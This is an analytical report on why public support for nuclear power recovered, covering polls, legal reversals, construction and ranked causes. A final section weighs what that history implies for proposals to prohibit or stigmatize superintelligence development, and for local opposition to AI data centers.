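Nobody has convincingly explained why men and women differ in their views of nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion* lists several possible reasons, including that women are more cautious about risk, have less trust in the companies and agencies that run reactors, and have less exposure to science and engineering, but says there is little evidence for choosing among them.

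Age has no consistent effect. People over 65 were the strongest supporters in ecoAmerica's poll, at 69 percent. In Gallup's poll, adults under 35 were the least likely to want more emphasis on nuclear power but the most willing to have a plant in their area. Each age group in a poll of about 1,000 people is small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### A plant in the area

Local opposition has fallen since Gallup first measured it, though how much depends on the starting year:

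| Gallup poll | Favor a plant in their area | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 63% | 44% |
| 2004 | 37% | 59% | 37% |
| 2005 | 35% | 63% | 44% |
| 2006 | 42% | 55% | 37% |
| 2007 | 40% | 59% | 44% |
| 2026 | 45% | 53% | 34% |

Opposition in 2026 was ten points lower than in 2001 but only two points lower than in 2006, a difference well within the margin of error. Gallup has no readings for the 19 years after 2007, a period that includes Fukushima. The decline may have happened in the 2020s, but these polls can't confirm it.

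Sixty-seven percent of women and 38 percent of men opposed a nuclear plant in their area, a gap as wide as the one on the national question. Among people who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, 71 percent favored a plant in their area.

Bisconti argues that the phrase "your area" in Gallup's question exaggerates resistance, because city dwellers may picture a reactor in the middle of town. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 70 percent of respondents said it would be acceptable to add a small modular reactor beside the nuclear plant nearest their home. But the nearest plant can be a hundred miles away, and people may accept a reactor without favoring it. Bisconti's question is the better guide to opinion on expanding an existing plant, but Gallup's is better for a new site.

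People who live near a reactor are more favorable still. *Public support for nuclear energy is highest among plant neighbors* (ANS Nuclear Cafe, 2022) reports on a 2022 survey, sponsored by the Nuclear Energy Institute, in which 78 percent of 910 people living within ten miles of a plant supported adding another reactor there. Living near a plant may reassure people, but the neighbors also include plant employees and their families, and people who feared reactors had a reason to live elsewhere.

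A trace of the stigma remains in what people think their neighbors believe. In Bisconti's 2026 poll, 77 percent of respondents favored nuclear energy, but only 58 percent thought that most people in their community did. If support were roughly the same everywhere, the other 42 percent were wrong about their neighbors, but some may have been right, since support varies from place to place and other polls put it lower. Still, the result resembles the British discussions of fusion, in which people treated the stigma as a social norm that they did not fully share.

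### New laws and unfunded targets

Belgium and Italy have changed their laws to allow new reactors, and Taiwan's voters have asked for a similar change, but Germany's phase-out law still stands. Other countries that never had a ban are also preparing for nuclear power. Finland's government proposed a new act in March 2026 to make licensing easier, and Estonia, which has no reactors, passed its first nuclear law in June (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026, *The Nuclear Renaissance*).

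Thirty-eight countries have also endorsed a 2023 pledge to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) calculates that meeting every national target would raise capacity from 423 gigawatts today to 1,457. But no reactor has been planned or even proposed for 559 gigawatts of that total. Companies would also have to start building reactors at about six times the current rate by the mid-2030s.

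Few of the countries that made the pledge have committed money to it. nuclear-news' *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (2026), which reprints an essay by the Australian economist John Quiggin, counts one final investment decision, for two reactors at Sizewell in England. Those reactors will start operating in the late 2030s at the earliest. France had identified three sites but had not made a final decision on any. Quiggin's count is slightly too harsh because it omits Canada, where construction of a small reactor had begun by mid-2026.

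### Where construction is happening

On July 1, 2026, 73 reactors were under construction, ten more than a year earlier and the most since 1987, according to the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey skeptical of the industry. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) summarizes the survey's findings. Green campaigns against nuclear power, but the main output figures nearly match those of the World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry.

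China is building 37 of the 73 reactors. IntelliNews (2026) reports that it had 64 operable reactors in September, so finishing those 37 would take it past the United States, which has 94. Russia's nuclear industry is building 29 reactors, 22 of them abroad. Chinese and Russian companies were responsible for 51 of the 52 reactors started worldwide between 2020 and 2025, and the other is in South Korea.

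The world's reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, but output outside China was 14 percent lower than in 2006. Nuclear power's share of all electricity was about 9 percent, roughly half its 1996 peak of 17.5 percent, because total supply had grown much faster than nuclear output. Solar panels generated more electricity than reactors for the first time in 2025, according to nuclear-news' *Gap between renewables and nuclear widens* (2026).

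Seven more reactors shut permanently in 2025, three of them in Belgium. The World Nuclear Association attributes four of the closures to political decisions. None of the reactors that started up that year was in North America or in Europe outside Russia.

Output is a poor measure of a change in attitudes that dates mostly from the 2020s. The 16 reactors that joined the grid from 2023 to 2025 took almost 11 years to build on average, so they reflect decisions made in the early 2010s or before. Construction starts respond sooner, but they showed no recovery in the West through 2025, and the Canadian reactor is the first sign of one.

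### Vogtle and the loss of skills

The two new reactors at Vogtle opened about seven years late and cost about $35 billion, instead of the planned $14 billion or so. Work had begun before engineers finished the detailed design, and a factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse, the designer, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. That year, utilities in South Carolina abandoned two half-built reactors of the same design after spending about $9 billion.

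European projects also ran late and over budget. Construction of Olkiluoto 3 in Finland began in 2005 with completion expected in 2009, but the reactor didn't begin regular operation until 2023. Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years to build instead of five and cost about four times its original budget.

Few workers at these companies had done this kind of work before. Suppliers of safety equipment have to document every part and weld to a standard that other customers don't require, and they stop maintaining that expertise when nuclear orders end. Experienced people also retire. An engineer who was 30 in 1974, when American orders were collapsing, was 69 when construction of the Vogtle reactors began in 2013.

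France had the same trouble even though it kept getting most of its electricity from reactors. It didn't start building any new reactors between 1991 and 2007, mainly because it already had enough, and much of the knowledge of how to build them disappeared during that time. A pause in construction can cause this loss whatever the reason for the pause, so the loss remains after public opinion recovers.

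Public opinion can change within a year, as it did in Europe in 2022, but crews and suppliers learn mostly by building reactors. At Vogtle, the builders reported that the second reactor needed less labor than the first. Such experience saves money only if the same people soon move on to another project. Utilities hesitate to order one while their only guide to the price is what the last project cost, and the first few buyers would have to pay to train the workers and suppliers that later projects would also use.

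China avoids this problem by building continuously. Its Zhangzhou 2 reactor took 62 months to build, a pace the World Nuclear Association links to building standardized designs in series. India also builds reactors regularly, but its Rajasthan 7 took 163 months, so steady work is not enough by itself. Chinese builders have other advantages, including cheap state finance. French costs rose even while France was building one reactor after another, so lost skills probably explain the recent delays better than they explain the whole price.

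In ecoAmerica's poll, the share of Americans concerned about the safety of nuclear power has dropped seven points since 2018, to 73 percent, and the share concerned about waste has dropped 12 points, to 72 percent. The share concerned about cost has risen to 70 percent.

### How long each step took

In the table, each country's count of years starts from the event that did most to turn it against nuclear power. Belgium had no accident or referendum of its own, so its count starts with the phase-out law.

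| Country | Decisive shock | Majority support | Legal reversal | Restored or new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1979, Three Mile Island | By 1994; lost by 2016 and regained by 2023 | No national ban to repeal | New reactors in 2023 and 2024 (44–45 years); **no closed plant restarted yet** |
| Germany | 2011, Fukushima | 2022–23 (11–12 years) | **Not yet** | **Not yet** |
| Japan | 2011, Fukushima | 2022–23, for restarts (11–12 years) | No ban to repeal; pledge to reduce dependence dropped in 2025 (14 years) | First restart under the new rules in 2015 (4 years); **no new reactor yet** |
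| Belgium | 2003, phase-out law | Date uncertain; support rose 12 points from 2021 to 2022 | 2025 (22 years) | Two reactors kept open past 2025; **none reopened or built yet** |
| Italy | 1986, Chernobyl | By 2026 (at most 40 years) | 2026 (40 years), **detailed rules not yet written** | **Not yet** |

Some of these dates are debatable. Italy's legal reversal took 15 years instead of 40 if counted from its second referendum, in 2011. Japan's majority supported only restarts, and when Savanta asked in late 2023 about using nuclear energy in general, opponents outnumbered supporters. The American figure in the last column leaves out reactors that utilities ordered before 1979 and opened later, the last in 2016.

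The steps also came in different orders. Japan restarted ten reactors before most people approved. In the United States, a majority supported nuclear power in most of Gallup's polls from 1994 to 2015, but utilities built few reactors. In Germany, opinion shifted in favor of nuclear power while the last three reactors were still running, but they closed anyway.

An average of the completed steps would understate how long recovery takes, because it would exclude countries that are still waiting. Germany has gone 15 years since Fukushima without a legal reversal. If Italy's first new plant opens in 2033, the earliest date its government hopes for, it will have gone 43 years without producing any nuclear electricity.

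## Which explanations of the reversal the evidence supports

Public opinion, law and construction changed in different orders in different countries, so what changed public opinion may differ from what changed the decisions of governments and companies. There is far more evidence about public opinion than about those decisions.

Researchers, pollsters and campaigners have offered seven main explanations for the rise in support. One of them is elite cues, meaning signals from politicians and other prominent people that their followers adopt. If an explanation is right, surveys should show a particular pattern:

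| Possible cause | When support should rise | Who should change most |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices and security | When energy is scarce or expensive | Everyone, especially in countries short of energy |
| Party and elite cues | When leaders change position | Supporters of those leaders |
| Fading memory and younger cohorts | Slowly, as accidents recede | People too young to remember them |
| Climate concern | As worry about the climate grows | The people who worry most |
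| Safer reactors or new designs | As safety improves or new designs appear | People who had feared accidents |
| Organized advocacy | During and after campaigns | People the campaigns reach |
| New electricity demand | After about 2023, mainly in the United States | People who expect shortages or new jobs |

### Energy prices and scarcity

Kuhika Gupta and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma compared combined results from nearly half a century of American polls on nuclear power with the country's energy security, accounting for the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. According to the Breakthrough Institute's review, energy insecurity explained about as much of the variation in support as all three accidents together. Eric Smith had similarly found in older polls that support for building plants rose with inflation and fuel prices.

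These are correlations between national trends, so causes that occurred together are hard to separate. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, and either event could account for low support afterward. But the accidents explain less than people often assume, because American support had already fallen by 10 to 20 points in the decade before Three Mile Island and was also falling before Fukushima.

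Gallup linked the record low in support for nuclear power in 2016 to cheap oil, and by 2023 it was describing a general rule that support is higher when oil is expensive, according to The Washington Times (2023). The latest rise doesn't fit that rule, because support went from 55 percent in March 2023 to 61 percent in March 2025 while oil became slightly cheaper. But natural gas, which matters far more for electricity, became more expensive, so a broader version of the price explanation may still hold.

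Support for nuclear power rose by 12 to 18 points in five European countries in 2022. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation based on energy prices and security, because support for coal plants rose too, and neither climate concern nor a better opinion of reactors would account for that.

### Sweden's parties

Sweden is a good place to look for the influence of political leaders, because its parties disagreed about nuclear power and researchers at the University of Gothenburg have surveyed opinion every year. In each survey, 1,500 to 1,900 people choose among four options, two that would end nuclear power and two that would continue it.

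The Christian Democrats signed a cross-party agreement on renewable electricity in 2016 but then campaigned for nuclear power before the 2018 election, and the larger Moderate party joined them in 2019. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who wanted to keep using nuclear power in the long term:

| Supporters of | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats | 31% | 67% | 71% | 67% |
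| Moderates | 49% | 62% | 80% | 75% |
| Sweden Democrats (nationalist right) | 50% | 66% | 81% | 78% |
| Social Democrats | 18% | 26% | 41% | 40% |
| Left Party | 8% | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| Greens | 7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| All respondents | 28% | 40% | 54% | 50% |

From 2018 to 2021, support for nuclear power rose by 36 points among Christian Democrats but by only 8 among Social Democrats, whose party still wanted to phase it out, as one would expect if people were following their leaders. But in 2022, when electricity prices soared, Social Democrats moved by 15 points, about as much as supporters of the Moderates and the Sweden Democrats. The price shock, which everyone felt, explains the 2022 shift better than a party campaign does.

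Holmberg (2023), in *Ännu ett kärnkraftsval*, gives the campaign more credit and argues that it wiped out the effect of Fukushima on Swedish opinion. That is plausible for the earlier rise. The 14-point jump in 2022 was the largest in a single year since the issue entered Swedish politics in the 1970s, but it looks too much like the jumps in other European countries to be mainly the work of Swedish politicians.

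The party figures are also uncertain, because the Christian Democrats are a small party and each of their percentages probably comes from about a hundred people. The respondents change from year to year, so the figures may partly reflect voters who joined the party because they already liked nuclear power. Holmberg thinks the issue did move voters between parties, enough to help bring down the Social Democratic government in 2022. Still, support among Christian Democrats had dropped from 46 to 20 percent between 2015 and 2016, the year their leaders signed the agreement, so their opinions seem to have followed the party's position in both directions.

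Party loyalty may also explain why Swedish support stayed high after the crisis. Holmberg and Rönnerstrand (2025) report in *Kärnkraftsopinionens ideologiska förankring* that media mentions of nuclear power fell by more than 60 percent between 2022 and 2024, while support slipped only from 54 to 50 percent. Electricity had also become much cheaper by then. In Hungarian-sponsored surveys across the European Union, by contrast, about half the increase in strong support disappeared.

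Holmberg and Rönnerstrand used a regression to relate political views to attitudes to nuclear power in 2024, measured on a five-point scale, controlling for sex, age and education. People on the far right were 1.4 points more favorable than people on the far left, and those with the most nationalist views were a further 1.0 point more favorable than those with the least. The most environmentally interested people were 0.5 points less favorable than the least interested. Free-market principles probably don't explain the right's enthusiasm, since the government's plan involved about 200 billion kronor in subsidies. The researchers suggest that people on the right may see reactors as support for national industry, but did not test this.

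### Leaders and party supporters in the United States

American evidence on elite cues is less clear. *Support for nuclear energy grows with climate change concerns* (Bisconti, 2021) attributes the 2010 and 2021 increases in support largely to Democrats responding to endorsements by Presidents Obama and Biden. Other things also changed in those years, but Democrats did become more favorable after Biden took office. The share of Democrats who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power rose ten points between 2021 and 2026, while Gallup found only a gradual rise among Republicans.

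The polls disagree about whether Democrats have been catching up with Republicans in support for nuclear power. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, support for more plants rose by 12 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans after 2020. The Breakthrough Institute also found that the gap between the parties barely changed from 2008 to 2018, as support rose and fell in both. When both parties move together, a shared experience such as rising prices is a likely cause, but leaders of both parties also endorsed nuclear power in the 2020s, which could have produced the same pattern.

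### Fading memory and younger generations

Many journalists attribute the change to people too young to remember the accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *A new generation finds promise in nuclear energy* (2024) describes young American advocates who never experienced the fear that followed Three Mile Island or the shock of Chernobyl.

The best evidence for such an effect comes from Denmark, where nuclear power was a fierce political issue from about 1975 to 1985 and then almost disappeared from debate until 2022. Hedegaard and Kongshøj (2025), in *Atomkraft, ja tak?*, expected people who were 15 to 25 during the dispute to remain the most opposed. In autumn 2022 they asked Danes to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the country would need nuclear power to meet its future energy needs. The group that was 15 to 25 during the dispute, born between 1950 and 1970, was 0.30 points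 less favorable than people born between 1990 and 2004. People born before 1950 did not differ clearly from the youngest group.

The oldest Danes were not the most opposed, as they should have been if opposition simply grew with age. This fits the idea that the political arguments of people's youth have a lasting influence on them. Hedegaard and Kongshøj acknowledge that a single survey can't prove this, because it can't fully separate the effects of age, generation and current events.

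Even if the generational effect is real, it is small. The 1950–1970 group made up about 37 percent of the main sample. Replacing all of them with people who thought like the youngest group would raise average agreement by 0.37 × 0.30, or about 0.11 points on a five-point scale, and would take decades.

Generational change is also too slow to explain the American recovery. About one in seven American adults in 2025 had turned 18 since 2016. If these new adults were 20 points more favorable than the people they replaced, national support would have risen by about 3 points, but it rose by 17.

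Young people are not reliably more favorable either. In Sweden, people under 30 were the least supportive age group in 2022, and support rose by 24 to 29 points in every age group between 2018 and 2022. American results conflict. AGCI's *August 2024 Research Review* (2024) cites research in which people born since the 1990s had fewer negative feelings about nuclear energy, but Bisconti Research (2026) found few notable differences by age.

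Japan fits the generational explanation better, since young adults there are the strongest supporters of restarts. Kitada (2024), in *Factors Showing That Young Japanese Are More Positive*, used two web surveys to compare people in their 20s and 60s. The younger group followed the news less, knew fewer negative facts about nuclear power and tended to accept it indifferently as part of the status quo. They also put more weight on cheap, steady electricity. Their acceptance seems to come partly from not having thought much about the risks, so a new accident could change it.

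Memory can also fade in people who lived through an accident, but they can lose interest in the accident without accepting the technology. *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* tracked Google searches and found that interest fell to half its peak within about a week of the Fukushima disaster, and to a fifth within five weeks. Yet opposition to reactor restarts remained the most common view for more than a decade.

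The size of Fukushima's effect on opinion outside Japan is uncertain. In Britain, *Reconciling nuclear risk* describes only a moderate, short-lived dip in support. Gallup found no drop in the United States within a year of the accident, but Soni (2018), in *Investigating the longitudinal impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on public opinion*, examined seven years of American surveys and found that support had not recovered. In the University of Oklahoma's yearly surveys, support for new reactors among people with an opinion also fell below half after the accident and returned above half only in 2021 and 2022. Ten years of low support followed by a recovery is equally compatible with fading memory and with ten years of mostly cheap energy.

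### Climate concern

The people most worried about climate change are usually among nuclear power's strongest opponents, which is evidence against the idea that climate concern drove the recovery. In Sweden in 2022, 52 percent of people who were very worried about climate change wanted to phase out nuclear power, compared with 2 percent of those who were not worried at all. In the United States, the Oklahoma researchers found less support among people worried about climate change in every survey from 2006 to 2022. Republicans have also been more favorable than Democrats in every Pew survey since 2016.

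Those comparisons show who supports nuclear power but don't explain why support changed. Climate concern could still have raised support among worried people from a very low level, but Americans' worry about the climate did not grow enough to explain the trend. The American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* describes a survey by Stanford University and the research organization Resources for the Future, in which support for nuclear power rose from 33 percent in 2013 to 44 percent in 2024 while opinion on climate change hardly moved.

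Climate concern may be becoming less tied to opposition to nuclear power among the young. In Denmark, each additional point on a five-point index of climate concern was associated with 0.65 points less agreement that nuclear power was necessary among people born between 1950 and 1970, but only 0.27 points less among those born since 1990. Left-wing voters were also less favorable than center-right voters by 1.55 points in the older group, but by only 0.44 in the youngest. Young left-wing Danes first encountered nuclear power as a possible climate policy, while their parents' generation learned about it from the anti-nuclear movement.

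Climate change was nevertheless prominent in public arguments. For a master's thesis, *The Adaptation of Discourses on Nuclear Energy in Times of Crisis*, Pritchard (2023) examined 75 news items each from the United States and Britain, published between January and October 2022. Two of the three main American positions and two of the four British ones, for and against nuclear power, centered on the climate. But an argument people hear often isn't necessarily the one that persuades them. Climate policy probably mattered more to politicians, especially those on the left, who needed a reason for supporting reactors that their own voters could respect.

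### Did reactors seem safer, or more necessary?

Support for nuclear power may have risen because people now see less danger in it, or because they need electricity enough to accept a danger they still see. If people reconsidered the danger after looking at the evidence, the recovery would be an example of a society correcting an exaggerated fear, but if they mainly needed the electricity, we can learn little from the recovery about whether the original fear was justified.

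The Oklahoma researchers measured perceived risks and benefits separately in summer 2022, as they explain in Innovation News Network:

| | Benefits high | Benefits low |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks high** | 53% | 10% |
| **Risks low** | 20% | 5% |

The remaining 12 percent were in the middle. In all, 73 percent rated the benefits as high, but 63 percent also rated the risks as high. Only a fifth of Americans saw nuclear power as both useful and fairly safe. Yet most people who took a side that year supported new reactors.

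In the study's statistical models of which beliefs went with support, reliability was the most important benefit, followed by energy independence. Climate and environmental benefits made little or no difference once those two benefits and the perceived risks were accounted for. Among the risks, fear of an accident that released a large amount of radiation mattered most, and fear of an accident with spent fuel during transport or temporary storage mattered almost as much. Perceived risk therefore still strongly divides supporters from opponents, even if it did not change enough to cause the recovery.

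Other surveys suggest that the need for nuclear power grew more than confidence in its safety. In 2019, when American support had partly recovered from its low, 47 percent of people considered the country's nuclear plants safe and 49 percent did not, according to World Nuclear News' *US public opinion evenly split on nuclear*. Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveys described in Live Science's *Americans Warm to Nuclear Power and Sour on Oil* found that support also rose between 2002 and 2007, a period of rising energy prices, though only 28 percent agreed that waste could be stored safely for long periods.

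Fear has declined somewhat in ecoAmerica's polls, though nearly three-quarters of Americans are still concerned about nuclear safety. The Breakthrough Institute notes that people tend to play down the dangers of things they want, so need may explain part of the decline. It is therefore hard to tell from a fall in perceived risk alone whether people have learned anything about safety.

The kind of fear may have changed as well. In a 1978 study, people rated nuclear power as extremely dreaded and its risks as extremely unknown, meaning new, poorly understood and slow to show harm. When researchers repeated the study decades later, people still dreaded nuclear power but considered its risks much less unknown, apparently because the technology had become more familiar.

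Answers about specific projects show the same mixture of acceptance and worry. In their European experiment with hypothetical nuclear projects, Biten Butorac and colleagues found that people preferred smaller plants farther from their homes. People who saw a reactor as an ordinary factory would have less reason to care about distance, though some may have disliked the idea of any large plant nearby.

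In a side test, the same researchers found that calling fusion "nuclear fusion" instead of just "fusion" had no statistically significant effect on support. The word "nuclear" may stigmatize less than it once did, at least for a technology that few people know well.

Perceived risk and benefit still leave much of the support for nuclear power unexplained. *Nuclear energy acceptance in Poland* found that people with liberal views thought the benefits of nuclear power outweighed the risks but did not want to continue investing in it. Conservatives thought the risks outweighed the benefits but wanted to continue investing. Political identity may sometimes determine whether people support nuclear power, regardless of how they judge the technology.

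New designs appeal to some people who dislike existing reactors. In the Oklahoma surveys, 60 to 75 percent of Americans with an opinion have supported small modular reactors since 2018. Among those most worried about climate change, 65 percent supported them in 2022, while fewer than half supported conventional ones. In Sweden, only 31 percent viewed investment in small reactors positively in 2024, and 30 percent had no opinion. But a preference for new designs can't explain why people accepted the reactors that Japan restarted and that Belgium and California kept open, because those were old.

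### Campaigners and data centers

Organized advocacy is the hardest cause to judge because campaigners often choose places where they have a chance of winning, and their efforts in the early 2020s coincided with the energy crisis. At Diablo Canyon they succeeded only after California ran short of electricity. No survey has measured how many people they persuaded. The effect could be large if Sweden's Christian Democrats count as advocates, but they are a parliamentary party and ran an election campaign, unlike groups such as Mothers for Nuclear.

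Electricity demand from data centers came too late to explain most of the change in opinion, though it may have contributed since 2024. Gallup linked the recent growth in interest to rising energy demand, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' summary *Nuclear Energy Gains Popularity*. Demand mattered more for decisions such as restarting Three Mile Island.

### How India's nuclear industry lost its stigma

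India's nuclear industry is a rare case where researchers have directly studied the removal of a stigma. The stigma came mainly from foreign governments. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Other countries then restricted its access to nuclear technology and fuel. In Keshari's *Indian Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors are Now Among the Best-Performing Globally*, Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, calls these restrictions a basic political obstacle to the country's civilian program. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their main restrictions.

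Stigmatized companies often hide their connection to the disliked industry, dilute it by adding other business, or win over their critics. Gopakumar, Ram Mohan and Awasthi (2024), in *Moving the mountain*, argue that an industry vital to the national interest may be unable to do these things. From a qualitative study, they conclude that India's nuclear industry instead removed its stigma by depending less on the countries that shunned it and by behaving responsibly, which changed how those countries classified it. For example, India had developed its own heavy-water reactors, and before the exemption it agreed to open more of its civilian plants to international inspection and to continue a moratorium on weapons tests.

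This study covers one industry, so it cannot show that the same result would have followed without responsible behavior. The United States also wanted India as a strategic partner and a customer for reactors, and it pressed other governments to approve the exemption. As with public opinion in Europe, need may explain much of the result.

The Indian method would be hard to copy in a democracy where the opposition comes from citizens. A few dozen governments can negotiate terms, check that India keeps them and vote to lift a restriction, but a protest movement has no single body that can make such a bargain, and its members may object to reactors however well their owners behave. India has had anti-nuclear protests, notably at the Kudankulam plant in 2011 and 2012, but *The future of nuclear energy in India* (Gupta, Ripberger and colleagues, 2021) found substantial public support in a national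 survey, and the industry was not trying to win back a hostile public.

A state industry can also reduce its dependence on outsiders more easily, because it can keep building with public money while they shun it, as France's state utility did despite large protests. A private utility in the United States or Germany needs the agreement of lenders, regulators and politicians, and opponents can put pressure on all of them. The closest American equivalent to state funding is a long contract with a technology company, but that doesn't protect a reactor's owner from a hostile legislature.

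Responsible conduct does not seem to be enough to win public support. American plants operated for 37 years after Three Mile Island without another accident on that scale, yet Gallup's measure of support reached its lowest point at the end of that period. Responsible conduct is probably still necessary, because an accident or a fraud like the one at Hamaoka can destroy trust.

Losing the stigma did not give India a large nuclear industry either. *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India* (Tellis 2024) still describes nuclear power there as an "unfulfilled promise" that needs major reforms and more foreign participation. The country has only 8.8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, slightly more than the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

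### A ranking of the causes

The table below ranks the causes by how much each probably contributed to the rise in public support. The last column shows how much confidence each judgment warrants.

| Rank | Cause | Probable contribution to public support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Energy prices and security | Largest cause of the 2022 jump in Europe and Japan, and part of the American rise | High for 2022, moderate for the United States |
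| 2 | Party and elite cues | Much of Sweden's rise before 2022, and probably some of the rise among American Democrats | Moderate |
| 3 | Climate concern | Small direct effect on most people, larger among politicians and perhaps the young left | Moderate |
| 4 | Fading memory and younger cohorts | A few points in most countries, possibly more in Japan | Moderate |
| 5 | New electricity demand | Little before 2024, perhaps some of the American rise since | Low |
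| 6 | Safer reactors or new designs | Some support for future plants, little for old ones | Moderate |
| 7 | Organized advocacy | Unknown, probably small outside party politics | Low |

The explanations rank differently for decisions about reactors. New electricity demand would be near the top in the United States. Organized advocacy would probably move up too, because a small group can influence a governor or a party congress without changing national opinion. Energy security would still rank first in Europe.

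The main gap in the evidence is that most surveys sample different people each time, so they cannot show who changed their minds or what those people believed before. *The impact of accident attention, ideology, and environmentalism on American attitudes* followed the same Americans through three surveys in 2010 and 2011, but these covered the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and Fukushima, not the recovery. A similar study that began before 2022 and measured views on danger and need separately could confirm or overturn the ranking. Perceived safety would rank much higher if former opponents had stopped seeing reactors as dangerous before energy prices rose.

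## What the nuclear case implies for a taboo on superintelligence

Support for nuclear power recovered mainly because people needed electricity, and much less because they had learned anything new about its dangers. Most supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks, want the ban to last only until the danger has passed. Nuclear power offers some evidence on whether that is realistic, because it is one of the few technologies that rich democracies have shunned and then partly taken back.

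### The proposed prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched a petition called the *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. The one-sentence petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". By late 2026 it had 71,390 signatures.

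The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. They don't all describe the demand in the same way. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text allows both readings because its conditions make the prohibition temporary in principle, but it sets no end date.

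Polls suggest that Americans agree with it. In the institute's survey, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 69 percent supported a prohibition with conditions similar to the petition's, and 9 percent disagreed. Campaigners published both polls, and the questions were easy to say yes to because few people would argue for building something before experts think it is safe.

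The petition leaves open how a ban would work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid some research on better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

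### Miller's case for moral stigma

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thinks that laws and treaties will come too late unless people first come to see building superintelligence as evil. He wants the public to shame the people who do it. In 2023 he described four things that such a stigma could cut off:

- **Talent.** AI researchers are used to high status and could easily find other well-paid work, so many would leave a despised field.
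- **Money.** Investors would avoid AI companies as some already avoid tobacco and weapons.
- **Suppliers.** Chip makers, landlords, banks and law firms would not want the association.
- **Legal permission.** Governments find it easier to ban what voters already condemn, as they did with chemical weapons and human cloning.

Miller also argues that a stigma would partly enforce itself, because colleagues and neighbors would report violators even without a surveillance state. He rejects violence and has said that a backlash strong enough to pause AI for a few decades would be about right.

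Some people who share Miller's fears object that shame should fall only on those responsible for building superintelligence, not on everyone associated with AI, including safety researchers. Miller largely agreed and said he had no quarrel with narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But his theory suggests that the public would not make this distinction. He expects disgust to spread by association from a laboratory to its parent company and its suppliers. If it does, it would probably reach self-driving cars too, just as nuclear power's stigma covered the whole industry.

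The nuclear evidence gives Miller's strategy only modest support. When press coverage turned more negative, American utilities were somewhat more likely to cancel reactors, but they still finished dozens in the decade after Three Mile Island. Halting most projects was enough to shrink the industry, but Miller's strategy requires a stigma that stops every project capable of producing superintelligence.

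### Opposition to data centers is not yet a taboo

Americans did turn against one part of the AI industry in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent opposed having an AI data center built near them, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. Gallup asked both questions in the same March survey, in parallel wording:

| Oppose construction in their area | Nuclear plant | AI data center |
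|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53% | 71% |
| Men | 38% | 68% |
| Women | 67% | 76% |
| Republicans | 43% | 63% |
| Democrats | 57% | 75% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 47% | 74% |

The large gap between men and women over nuclear power nearly disappears for data centers, which most people in every group dislike.

Opposition then grew from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March to 61 percent in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). These figures are lower than Gallup's partly because Annenberg's respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed construction.

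On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it. In an NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community. The ballot results overstate national opposition, because places where people were already angry were the most likely to hold a vote. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

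Few of these people were voting against superintelligence. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned data centers' use of resources such as water and energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills, and only a minority mentioned AI itself. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium that would end once the state had passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. A company could comply with all those laws and still train a superintelligence in its data center.

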